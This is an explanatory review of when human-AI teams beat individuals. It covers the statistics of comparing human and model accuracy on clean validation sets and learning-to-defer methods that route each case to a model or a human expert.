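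In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a single cutoff for error correlation, above which no team could beat its better member, but their formula and their explanation of it are inconsistent. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives a cutoff of 3.2, which is impossible for a correlation, while the explanation gives 0.8. The formula's cutoff also rises as the partners become more accurate, whereas under the explanation it falls toward zero. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe the formula as exact only for partners close to chance, which excludes most of the people and models an entry condition would compare.

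### Why confidence alone cannot guarantee a good team

The ideal combiner knows how the human's and the machine's scores vary together. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked what a combiner can guarantee without that knowledge. In their setting, each case has two possible answers, and each member gives a probability for each case. The probabilities are calibrated, so if a doctor gives a group of patients a 70% chance of disease, 70% of them have it. The combiner uses a fixed policy to turn the members' probabilities into a yes or no.

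Peng and colleagues call a policy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *worst* member in every possible situation. This is a very weak requirement, yet they prove that any reliable policy must in effect always follow the same member. The only real exception is when another member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. The theorem covers even policies that use each member's probability on every case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering policies that use only the members' overall accuracy.

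The proof builds a situation in which a given policy fails. Take the policy of averaging the two probabilities and answering "sick" if the average is above 50%, and apply it to these 12 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Human's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Answer from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 70% | Sick (wrong) |
| 2 | Sick | 40% | 100% | Sick |
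| 7 | Sick | 100% | 70% | Sick |

Both members are calibrated. The human gives a 40% chance to five patients, of whom two are sick, and the model gives a 70% chance to ten patients, of whom seven are sick. If any chance above 50% counts as "sick", the human gets 10 patients right and the model gets 9. Averaging their probabilities also gets 9 right, the same as the worse member.

If we add 12 more patients with the human's and the model's roles swapped, the human and the model each get 19 of the 24 right, but the average gets only 18. The general proof uses the same construction for any policy that sometimes overrules the human and sometimes the model. It takes a pair of probabilities at which the policy overrules the human and another at which it overrules the model, builds a situation around each in which the policy is wrong, and mixes the two.

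The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. It applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more than two classes. The exception for certainty suggests a cautious way to work together, in which one member decides every case unless the other is completely sure that the decision is wrong. But "completely sure" has to mean never wrong, because a member who is 95% sure may be much less reliable in the cases where the other disagrees.

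The problem goes away if the developer knows which answers the two members give on the same case. In the example, every patient given 40% by one member and 70% by the other is healthy. A developer who had seen enough such patients could correct those answers and get all 24 right.

An entry condition starts with this kind of data, because the person and the model label the same clean validation set. It then reduces the data to two totals, which would both be 19 in the example. L2CU uses joint information to train its joint model, but not to decide whom to admit.

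Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach a similar result for numerical estimates. They consider, for example, a scientist choosing experiments who can easily get AI forecasts but rarely learns whether they were right. If the scientist knew exactly how the forecasts related to the truth, any forecast that wasn't completely redundant would help. Without that knowledge, the scientist can still be sure of a benefit if the forecasts have at least some known minimum link with the truth and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the scientist's own. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI, a less accurate scientist, or both. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors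 that others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them.

### When people combine the answers themselves

In many workplaces, a person sees the AI's answer, combines it with their own judgment, and then decides. In Amin and colleagues' framework for this situation, people mistake the AI's advice for independent evidence, an error known as correlation neglect. The damage depends on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

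The framework measures how informative each source is by its precision, which is higher when its estimates are less noisy. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The average squared error of each arrangement is then

human alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

human with AI = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

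The first term in the last line is the error the person would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the cost of overlap, which includes the cost of counting shared evidence twice. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 shows which arrangement is best as the AI improves:

| Share of the AI's evidence the human already has | Human alone is best when τ_A is | Human with AI is best when τ_A is | AI alone is best when τ_A is |
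|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 50% | Never | Below 1.41 | Above 1.41 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With 80% overlap, the replacement rule correctly removes the human as soon as the AI becomes more accurate. With 25% overlap, it does so much too early, because the person remains useful until the AI's evidence is more than two and a half times as precise as their own. Rejecting people who are more accurate than the model, as the L2CU rule does, would also be a mistake at 25% overlap, since even a weak AI would help them.

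In this framework, the AI alone eventually outperforms the team only because people never learn to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own. If they combined the evidence perfectly, they would always add something, however good the AI became. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognize shared evidence, or designing interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows. Either could make someone worth keeping on the team without changing that person's accuracy score or the AI's.

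## Measuring the human and the model on clean items

A clean validation set gives only estimates of the human's and the model's accuracies, even where comparing them is the right way to choose. An estimate can be wrong because of chance in which items were selected, or because the test differs from the job.

### How often luck decides

On CIFAR-10H, only the base model was right on 5.78% of cases and only the human on 2.65%, a gap of about 3 points. Suppose a new user has exactly these rates and labels 200 images, the size of L2CU's validation set for that dataset. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between the two scores, so its variance depends on only two shares:

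variance of the measured gap = (b + c − (b − c)²) / n

Here b is the share of items that only the model gets right, c is the share that only the human gets right, and n is the number of items. The square root of the variance is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. For this user it is about 2 points, or two-thirds of the gap.

The user would therefore outscore the model about 5% of the time and tie with it about 3%. In either case, the replacement rule would wrongly keep the user, and the L2CU rule would wrongly reject them.

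| Items | Standard error of the gap | Chance that either rule decides wrongly | Chance that a significance test detects the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.2 points | 22% | 16% |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 8% | 34% |
| 670 | 1.1 points | 0.3% | 80% |

L2CU used only 80 items for Chaoyang. The 670 in the last row comes from a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied to rankings of language models:

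items needed = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Even large tests can fall short of this standard. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was too small to separate four of the nine neighboring pairs among its top ten models, or six after allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject. A hospital would have the same problem with similar images if its 200 images came from only 20 patients.

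Tests in crowdsourcing are usually much shorter. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred questions with known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of questions should be the square root of how many labels the worker provides, which is 99 for someone labeling 9,800 images. Tests of this length may be enough to catch a careless worker, but not to tell 94% accuracy from 97%.

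Scoring the human and the model on the same items usually makes them easier to compare, because hard items lower both scores and part of the luck cancels out. For the language models, Kotawala found that this typically cut the number of items needed by more than half. The reduction depends on how much the errors overlap, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that a paired test has more power when the two sides agree more often. For the CIFAR-10H user, whose simulated errors barely overlap with the model's, pairing reduces the variance by only about 1%. So at any given pair of accuracies, people whose errors overlap least with the model's can add the most to it, but they are also the hardest to compare with it.

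For such people, a developer with a larger pool of clean items can reduce the chance of a wrong decision by scoring the model on all of them, which takes little compute, and asking each person to label only 200. If the developer knew the model's accuracy exactly, the chance of a wrong decision about the CIFAR-10H user would fall from 8% to about 2%. Using the larger pool also avoids an error shared by all users. If the model were scored only on the same 200 images that every user labels, a lucky score would raise the entry threshold for all of them.

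### McNemar's test and the undecided cases

The Spitz study used McNemar's test, which checks whether a gap in accuracy is larger than chance would explain. If the human and the model were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right on an item that only one of them got right. Between the classifier and the pathologist who scored 81, there were 18 such items, and the classifier was right on 13. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 9.6% of the time, so the eight-point gap fails the usual 5% standard even before Lucassen and colleagues' correction for making four comparisons. The gap would still have triggered either entry condition.

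That calculation uses the exact version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found too cautious. They calculated that, across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the exact test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average, when up to 5% is allowed. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples. For the Spitz pathologist, it lowers the p value from 0.096 to 0.064, which still doesn't meet the standard.

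Failing the test means that the data can't settle whether the human or the model is more accurate, not that they are equally accurate. Neither entry condition has an outcome for this case. A developer could add one by acting only when the measured gap is at least two standard errors from zero, which on 200 items is about 4 points, or eight images. For the CIFAR-10H user, this would almost eliminate wrong decisions, but it would produce no decision about two-thirds of the time.

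The developer then needs a default for people whose cases are still undecided. Under the replacement rule, the cautious choice is to keep them, since setting someone aside is harder to undo than keeping them. Under the L2CU rule, it is probably better to admit them, because the alteration rates on CIFAR-10H suggest that the joint model helps nearly everyone whose accuracy is close to the base model's.

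A margin prevents action on gaps that are real but too small to matter. A hospital might decide that a one-point gap isn't worth acting on, however many slides confirm it. It could then require the measured gap to exceed one point by two standard errors.

People whose results are inconclusive could also take more tests, but checking the result after each batch and stopping at the first significant one makes a false alarm more likely. Kotawala used a version of the statistical test that stays valid under continual checking, and its threshold was about twice as high.

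### Testing thousands of people once each

If all 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers had the same 3-point gap, testing each of them once on 200 images would produce about 200 wrong decisions. For workers whose true accuracy is close to the model's, the decision would be little better than chance.

*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) also points out that a crowd worker with a high measured error rate may just have been unlucky, and that a requester who fires many good workers gets a bad reputation and finds it harder to attract others. Schools have the same problem with ratings based on pupils' test scores. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* estimates that comparing a teacher with the average gives the wrong answer about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three.

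When there are many people to judge, the spread of their scores makes it possible to correct for some of the luck. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review a method called empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the group average:

shrunken score = average + [V_true / (V_true + V_noise)] × (score − average)

V_true is the variance of people's true accuracies, and V_noise is the variance from testing each person on a limited number of items. Suppose workers' true accuracies average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test of 200 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fraction in brackets is 0.63, and a worker who scores 98% has a shrunken score of 96.9%. If the model's accuracy is 97.1%, the worker's raw score is above it but the shrunken score is just below, so shrinkage reverses the decision under both rules.

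Shrinkage makes the decisions more accurate as a group, but it underestimates people of exceptional ability. Someone whose true accuracy is 98% could fairly object that their estimate is lower only because other people scored worse. Hull and Kolesár don't recommend the method for estimating a particular person's performance. For a worker near the threshold, using more test items is better than adjusting the estimate with other people's scores.

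### The answer key

Errors in the answer key can distort the measured gap more than chance does. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 200 items, and the model learned from the same source and repeats all four mistakes. A human who labels those items correctly loses credit for four items, and the model gains credit for four. The measured gap moves by eight items, or 4 percentage points, which is more than the true gap on CIFAR-10H. Adding more items from the same source would not reduce this error.

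An independent answer key avoids this problem. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained 13 classifiers on the error-prone human labels in CIFAR-10N and graded them against CIFAR-10's own labels. The classifiers were right on 84.5% to 90% of images, compared with 82% to 83% for the people. So a model can outperform the people it learned from. An answer key made from those people's labels could not have shown this reliably, because it would have marked the classifiers correct for copying common mistakes.

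Developers should also not use the key to choose the model. A developer who tries 20 models on the same 200 items and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, and the winner's score will be too high.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires test questions to have answers known with certainty and to follow the same distribution as the rest of the work. These requirements can conflict, because real work includes ambiguous cases. A test without ambiguous cases may be easier than the job, and it leaves out the cases where a second opinion could be most useful. A hospital could include such cases if later evidence, such as a genetic test or the course of the disease, settled the answer.

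### The test conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human scores depend on the way people take a test. It used 960 two-choice questions about images, taken from ten tests for AI models. Participants saw each image for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked. They saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

People were right 66.9% of the time when they got only a glimpse and didn't know the question beforehand, and 13 of 20 models beat them. When they knew the question and could take their time, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only 6 models beat them. Changing only the viewing condition would therefore reverse the result of both entry conditions for seven models.

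The screen can also affect measured human accuracy. One of the tests, V*, involves finding small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured only 60.6% in their best condition. The figures aren't fully comparable, since the published one covers the whole test with its original answer options. But Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen, and they recommend letting people zoom in. If a pathologist makes errors because they can't zoom in on a slide, a joint correctness table would record those errors as cases that only the model can solve.

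Research on fair comparison offers some guidance, though it mostly has a different purpose. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows from what it shows on a particular test. To compare knowledge, he recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment he describes, people saw patterns that look like meaningless noise but that a neural network labels as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that task demands can also hide a model's abilities.

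Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, turn these ideas into practical advice, such as giving people and the model the same items and trying out the test on a few people first. In their experiment, 134 people and a classifier learned to recognize computer-generated nonsense shapes. The shapes had letters for names, and both choices were meant to keep people from drawing on past experience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.

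Testing the human and the model under the same conditions makes sense for comparing their abilities, but an entry condition is used to make a staffing decision. Cowley and colleagues give the example of a driver who uses knowledge of streets and signs to anticipate where pedestrians will appear. An employer would want to count that knowledge, even though an experimenter might want to exclude it. A pathologist on the job may know the patient's history, order another stain, or ask a colleague, and a test that only involves labeling a single slide measures none of this. The hospital should therefore test each side under its own working conditions, even if those conditions differ. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI's, which would let others judge whether the differences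 were reasonable.

Practice and fatigue also affect the human's score but not the model's. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, known-answer questions with feedback can train workers, so a person's accuracy may rise during a test. If the pool of questions is small, workers may also come to recognize them. Fatigue lowers accuracy. At two minutes per slide, a test of 670 slides would take more than 22 hours, so the hospital would have to spread it over many sessions. Otherwise the additional slides would reduce the sampling error, but fatigue would lower the pathologist's score below what it would be on an ordinary day.

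### The mix of cases and the cost of errors

An accuracy score is an average over a particular mix of cases, and a different mix can change who comes out ahead. In Cowley and colleagues' experiment, people and the classifier saw five examples of some types of object and only one example of a new type. These are the results on the harder trials:

| Type of object | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
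| Five examples seen | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One example seen | 70.4% | 36.7% |

If one object in six is of the new type, the classifier's overall accuracy is 72.5% and people's is 71.7%. If one in four is, the classifier's accuracy drops to 68.9% and people's stays at about 71.5%. Accuracy on each type is the same in both cases, but the decision under both entry conditions changes.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs. The classifiers were more accurate overall, but people did better on images where the classifiers had low confidence. A hospital that starts using a new scanner or treating different patients might see more of these cases, and an old validation score would not reflect the change.

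L2CU's validation sets contain equal numbers of each class, so accuracy measured on them can be misleading when one class is rare in practice. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A human detects 99% of the sick and clears 94% of the healthy, while a model detects 90% and clears 98%. The human is more accurate on a balanced set (96.5% against 94%), but the model is more accurate on these patients (about 98% against 94%).

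| Measure | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Accuracy on real patients | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Sick patients missed, out of 10,000 patients | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 10,000 patients | 594 | 198 |

The human is more accurate than the model on the balanced test but less accurate on real patients. A developer can correct for this by weighting the accuracy on each class by how common that class is among real patients, but that requires a precise estimate for each class. With 20 healthy patients in the test, the human would make about one error on average and the model fewer than one, a difference too small to detect reliably.

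Even the corrected accuracy may rank the human and the model in the wrong order, because it gives a missed disease the same weight as a false alarm. In the example, the human misses nine fewer sick patients than the model but raises 396 more false alarms. The human is the better choice if one missed disease is worse than 44 false alarms. To use an entry condition here, the hospital would first have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease, then compare the total harm from each one's errors instead of their accuracies.

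### When human answers stop arriving

Models, people and cases all change, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison from time to time. The replacement rule makes this difficult because the people it sets aside give no new answers on live cases to compare with the model's. It also makes some errors permanent, since a person wrongly set aside has no further chance to reveal the mistake, whereas the answers of a person wrongly kept may still do so.

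This is less of a problem for the L2CU rule. The people it admits label every case before the joint model answers, and the people it rejects presumably label every case alone. The developer can run the base model on the same cases in the background. The comparison requires people to answer first, because an answer given after seeing the model's is no longer independent.

Under the replacement rule, the hospital could fix the problem by sending a random share of live cases to a person, who would answer without seeing the model's output. The share has to be random because cases that doctors pick, or that are difficult for the model, aren't typical. *CDAS* (2012), a crowdsourcing management system, is a rough precedent. It estimated workers' accuracy from a sample of their tasks because the platform's approval rates were a poor guide. The estimates became stable once the sample covered more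 than about 10% of tasks.

Suppose a hospital processes 100 slides a day and has a person read 5% of them. With the error rates from CIFAR-10H, it would take 134 working days to collect the 670 cases needed for 80% power, so the hospital might not notice for more than six months that the person had become the better reader. Having the person read 20% would shorten this to 34 days but require four times as much reading each day.

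The hospital would also need trusted answers for these cases, though only where the person and the model disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and the gap stays the same. At the CIFAR-10H rates, that means about 60 cases out of 670. (There are also statistical tests that need no trusted answers, because they compare the model with several people.)

A random sample includes few patients with a rare disease. If 1% of patients have it, a sample of 670 would include about seven. The hospital could have the person read more of the slides that the classifier flags as suspicious, as long as it weights the results to compensate. A slide with a 50% chance of selection would count as two slides, and one with a 5% chance would count as 20.

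If the model's answer still decides each case, the main drawback is the time it takes the person. At a 5% share, they would do 500 extra readings per 10,000 cases. But people may take less care over answers that change nothing, and someone who reads only five slides a day may get out of practice. Letting the person's answer stand on the retained cases might encourage more care, but with a 3-point accuracy gap it would also add about 16 errors per 10,000 cases for as long as the model remained more accurate.

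## Learning to defer: choosing the human or the model case by case

In learning to defer, a component called a router sends each case to either the model or the human, so a hospital doesn't have to make one choice for all its slides.

An entry condition also determines who decides, but the choice is the same for every case. When the model scores higher than the human, the replacement rule has the model decide every case. When the human scores at least as high as the model, the L2CU rule presumably has the model defer to the human on every case.

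### The best rule for a single case

If the model answers a case x, its best choice is the most probable class, and its risk of error is one minus that class's probability. If the human answers, the risk is one minus the human's chance of being right on cases like x. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it picks the lower risk every time, which means deferring when

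P(human right | x) ≥ max over y of P(true label is y | x)

Averaged over all cases, the left side becomes the human's accuracy and the right side becomes the model's. Comparing accuracy scores therefore applies the same test to averages instead of individual cases.

The averages can hide a lot. Suppose a pathologist and a classifier could each read 1,000 slides, of which 200 are faded:

| Slides | Model right | Human right | Who should decide | Right after routing |
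|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) | Model | 760 |
| 200 faded | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | Human | 160 |
| All 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 840 (84%) | | 920 (92%) |

The replacement rule would exclude the pathologist and get 88% of the slides right. The L2CU rule would admit the pathologist, but its joint model would need a human label for all 1,000 slides. The router gets 92% right and needs human labels for only 200.

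Routing also handles a change in the mix of cases better. If more than a third of the slides were faded, the pathologist would have the higher overall score, and both entry conditions would give the opposite result. The router would still send clear slides to the model and faded ones to the pathologist.

If the human is equally reliable on every kind of case, the router needs only the human's accuracy score and can defer whenever the model's confidence is below that score. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that this is Chow's rule, a decades-old policy under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is below a fixed threshold.

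A perfect router is never less accurate than the human or the model alone. But it always uses one of their two answers, so, unlike the combiner in the earlier fox example, it can't correct a case that both get wrong.

### Training the model and the router together

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the system has to learn them from past cases with a correct label y and a human label m. The goal is to minimize the system's errors, but neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, most of which leave the number of errors unchanged. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth penalty used in place of the error count.

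Madras, Pitassi and Zemel gave learning to defer its modern form in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), using a surrogate for tasks with two classes. Mozannar and Sontag objected that this loss was not consistent, meaning that minimizing it would not always produce the best rule, even with unlimited data. Their own loss treats "defer" as one more class:

loss = −log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_defer(x)

Here p_y and p_defer are the network's outputs for the correct class and for deferring. The softmax function makes the outputs for all the classes and for deferring add up to 1. The term 1[m = y] is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The loss always rewards predicting the correct class, but it rewards deferring only when the human was right.

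With enough data, and writing h for the human's chance of being right on x, the outputs approach

p_y = P(y | x) / (1 + h)

p_defer = h / (1 + h)

The probability of each diagnosis and the human's probability of being right are all divided by the same number, so the largest output still identifies the best choice. For a faded slide with a 60% chance of melanoma, a 40% chance of Spitz tumor and a human who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The system defers to the human because the human's output is the largest.

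Training the classifier first, estimating the human's reliability separately, and then comparing the two can fail. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, a simple classifier faces two groups of cases. The larger is too complicated for the classifier but easy for the human, and the smaller is easy for the classifier. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the router, the larger group can be sent to the human and the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one.

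Such a classifier might have poor accuracy overall because its training sacrificed accuracy on the cases meant for the human. The L2CU rule would then reject the human for being more accurate than the classifier, even though the classifier was trained to work with that human. The replacement rule would keep the human, but the hospital would have to rely on a weak classifier if the human were away.

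Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a flaw in the softmax version. The formulas above imply that the human's chance of being right is p_defer / (1 − p_defer), which exceeds 100% whenever p_defer is above one half. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, this happened for 39.4% of images. A system with this flaw can still route cases well, but a hospital couldn't use these probabilities to tell a doctor how reliable a decision is or to weigh the benefit of a reading against its cost.

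Their alternative asks a separate yes-or-no question about each class and another about whether the human will be right. If g is the network's score for the last question, then

P(human right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The average gap between predicted and actual reliability fell from 7.58% to 3.01%, even after the researchers had capped the softmax estimates at 100%. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

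### What has replaced these losses

Researchers have since proposed several replacements. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* introduced an asymmetric softmax that keeps proper class probabilities and bounds the estimate of the human's reliability. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) introduced a loss for models of limited flexibility. Minimizing this loss finds a classifier and router that together make no errors, if such a pair is available.

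A different problem appears when the router can choose among several people, because the softmax loss adds a term for every expert who was right. With 32 good experts, most of the training signal concerns deferring and little of it teaches the classifier. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) examines this damage to the classifier. One proposed remedy rewards deferral to only one correct expert per item, but Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this can suppress a specialist who is right on rare cases, because another expert keeps getting the credit. They instead use softmax only for the classes and give each expert a separate yes-or-no output.

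They compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely duplicated one another:

| Training method | Accuracy with 8 experts | Accuracy with 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a "defer" class | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| One correct expert per item | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Softmax for classes, separate output per expert | 91.8% | 91.9% |
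| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% |

The best deferral rule cannot do worse than the classifier alone, because it can ignore redundant experts. Systems trained with each of the four older losses did worse, so their training was at fault. Testing each expert's accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

With real labels from CIFAR-10H, the new loss brought the system to 96.2% accuracy, compared with about 89.0% for the classifier alone. Most of that gain comes from including people. A single CIFAR-10H label is right about 95% of the time, so the system was only about one point more accurate than a single person. The L2CU rule would have lost that point by rejecting people who outscored the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues also reached 96.2% with a classifier of nearly the same accuracy, but their method needs a human label for every image.

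### Working with someone new

All these methods need a record of how the human labeled past cases, and collecting one is expensive. A router trained on one radiologist's labels may send the wrong cases to a replacement.

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a router, L2D-Pop, on many people so that it can adapt to someone new. It needs 50 labeled cases from the new person for CIFAR-10 or traffic signs and 140 for photographs of skin lesions. A doctor could label these as a warm-up before a shift. One version gives more weight to the warm-up cases that resemble the current one, so it might send car pictures to someone who performs poorly overall but classifies cars well.

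L2D-Pop and L2CU's entry condition both start with a short test, but L2D-Pop uses the results to decide which cases a person should get, so someone with a low score may still get some cases.

In the experiments, L2D-Pop beat a router trained for the average person when people's skills differed, and the advantage shrank as their skills became more alike. When a new person had no labeled cases, the model handled nearly 99% of the work. That may be a safe default, but it excludes newcomers almost as completely as the replacement rule excludes low scorers.

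Fifty labels across ten classes is only five per class. Someone who is right 80% of the time on a class has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right, and could then be mistaken for a specialist. The experiments avoided much of this problem by using simulated experts who were perfect on certain classes.

L2D-Pop also needs many labels from the people it trains on. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces this burden by predicting where each person would be right or wrong and filling in the missing labels. With 100 real labels per training expert on CIFAR-10, the system reached about 89% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a deliberately weak classifier. On traffic signs, 86 labels per expert raised accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%. A new person still has to label 50 cases. Expert-agnostic learning to defer (EA-L2D),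 another 2025 method, also estimates a new person's strengths from past decisions.

Ramgolam and colleagues varied the skill of their simulated experts, which makes it possible to see what each entry condition would have done:

| Expert's accuracy | Classifier alone | With deferral | Replacement rule | L2CU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 76.3% | 72.7% | Sets the expert aside | Admits the expert |
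| About 50% | 76.3% | 81.2% | Sets the expert aside | Admits the expert |
| About 80% | 76.3% | 89.0% | Keeps the expert | Rejects the expert |

The replacement rule would have prevented a 3.6-point loss with the weakest expert but missed a 4.9-point gain with the middle one. The L2CU rule would presumably have left the strongest expert working alone, with an accuracy of about 80% instead of 89%.

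The first row supports some kind of entry test. A learned router makes mistakes, and if the expert is poor enough, these can outweigh the benefit of including them. But, as with L2CU's joint model, it would be better to test the team directly than to rely on the expert's accuracy alone.

### When people's skill changes

People get tired, improve with practice or develop biases, and a router trained on older labels may not account for these changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the router a running record of the person's recent right and wrong answers. They report that this router adapted better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

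This depends on learning the right answers quickly. If a hospital confirms a diagnosis by genetic testing two weeks later, the record can't show that a pathologist is tired this afternoon. The record also grows only when the person answers, so a router that stops deferring to a tired pathologist gets no evidence of recovery. The replacement rule has the same problem with people it has set aside, and sending the pathologist a small random share of cases would help here too.

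*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) updates the router as cases arrive and lets the set of available people change from one case to the next. Its training loss leaves out the scores of anyone who is absent, so the router doesn't learn to avoid people just because they were off duty.

### Joint answers and limits on workload

The best rule minimizes only errors, so it requires a human reading even when the expected benefit is tiny. One way to limit the workload is to add a penalty for each reading, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) shows how to include it in the loss. If the penalty equals 0.1 errors, the router should defer only when the human's chance of being right is at least 10 percentage points higher than the model's.

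However, a penalty for each case sent to the human gives poor control over how many cases the human handles. In the faded-slide example, the pathologist is 20 points better on all 200 faded slides, so the pathologist reads all of them if the penalty is below 0.2 errors per slide and none if it is above. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, describe a similar problem in training, where a small change in the penalty often makes the model take either every case or none.

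The CL2DC system lets the developer set a target for coverage, the share of cases the model handles alone. For each case, the system can choose the model alone or one particular human alone, and it adds a third kind of decision, a joint answer from the model and one particular human. With three pathologists, there are seven options.

It builds on two earlier systems. LECOMH combines the model's answer with labels from several people and is designed to use as few of those labels as possible. LECODU can also defer to people instead of combining their labels with the model's, but it picks the people at random.

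CL2DC gives each option a probability and chooses the most likely one. During training, it minimizes the expected loss under the condition that

average probability of choosing the model alone ≥ ε

If the average falls short, training adds a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall, with a weight that increases as training goes on. Zhang and colleagues expect that without this condition the system would involve a human almost every time, because the human experts are usually more accurate than the model.

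Suppose the hospital in the faded-slide example sets ε at 0.9 and the router meets it exactly. The pathologist can then read only 100 of the 200 faded slides, and accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. The hospital can decide whether the time saved is worth 20 more errors per 1,000 slides.

The condition applies to average probabilities, but the system chooses the option with the highest probability in each case. If the probabilities were 0.4 for the model alone and 0.6 for a joint answer in every case, the average would meet a 40% target, but the model would handle no cases alone. Developers therefore also need to check the share of cases the model actually handles alone.

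To compare systems, Zhang and colleagues trained each at several coverage targets and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is roughly the average accuracy across all divisions of labor:

| Dataset | Human labels | Deferral to one of several experts | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, two pathologists | Real | 83.02 | 82.89 | 84.79 |
| Chaoyang, three pathologists | Real | 87.93 | 85.71 | 88.91 |
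| NIH chest X-rays | Real | 90.14 | 88.19 | 91.53 |
| MiceBone | Real | 82.31 | 82.47 | 85.27 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | Simulated | 89.55 | 90.15 | 91.49 |
| Galaxy Zoo | Simulated | 92.38 | 92.67 | 93.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Simulated | 78.84 | 81.17 | 88.88 |

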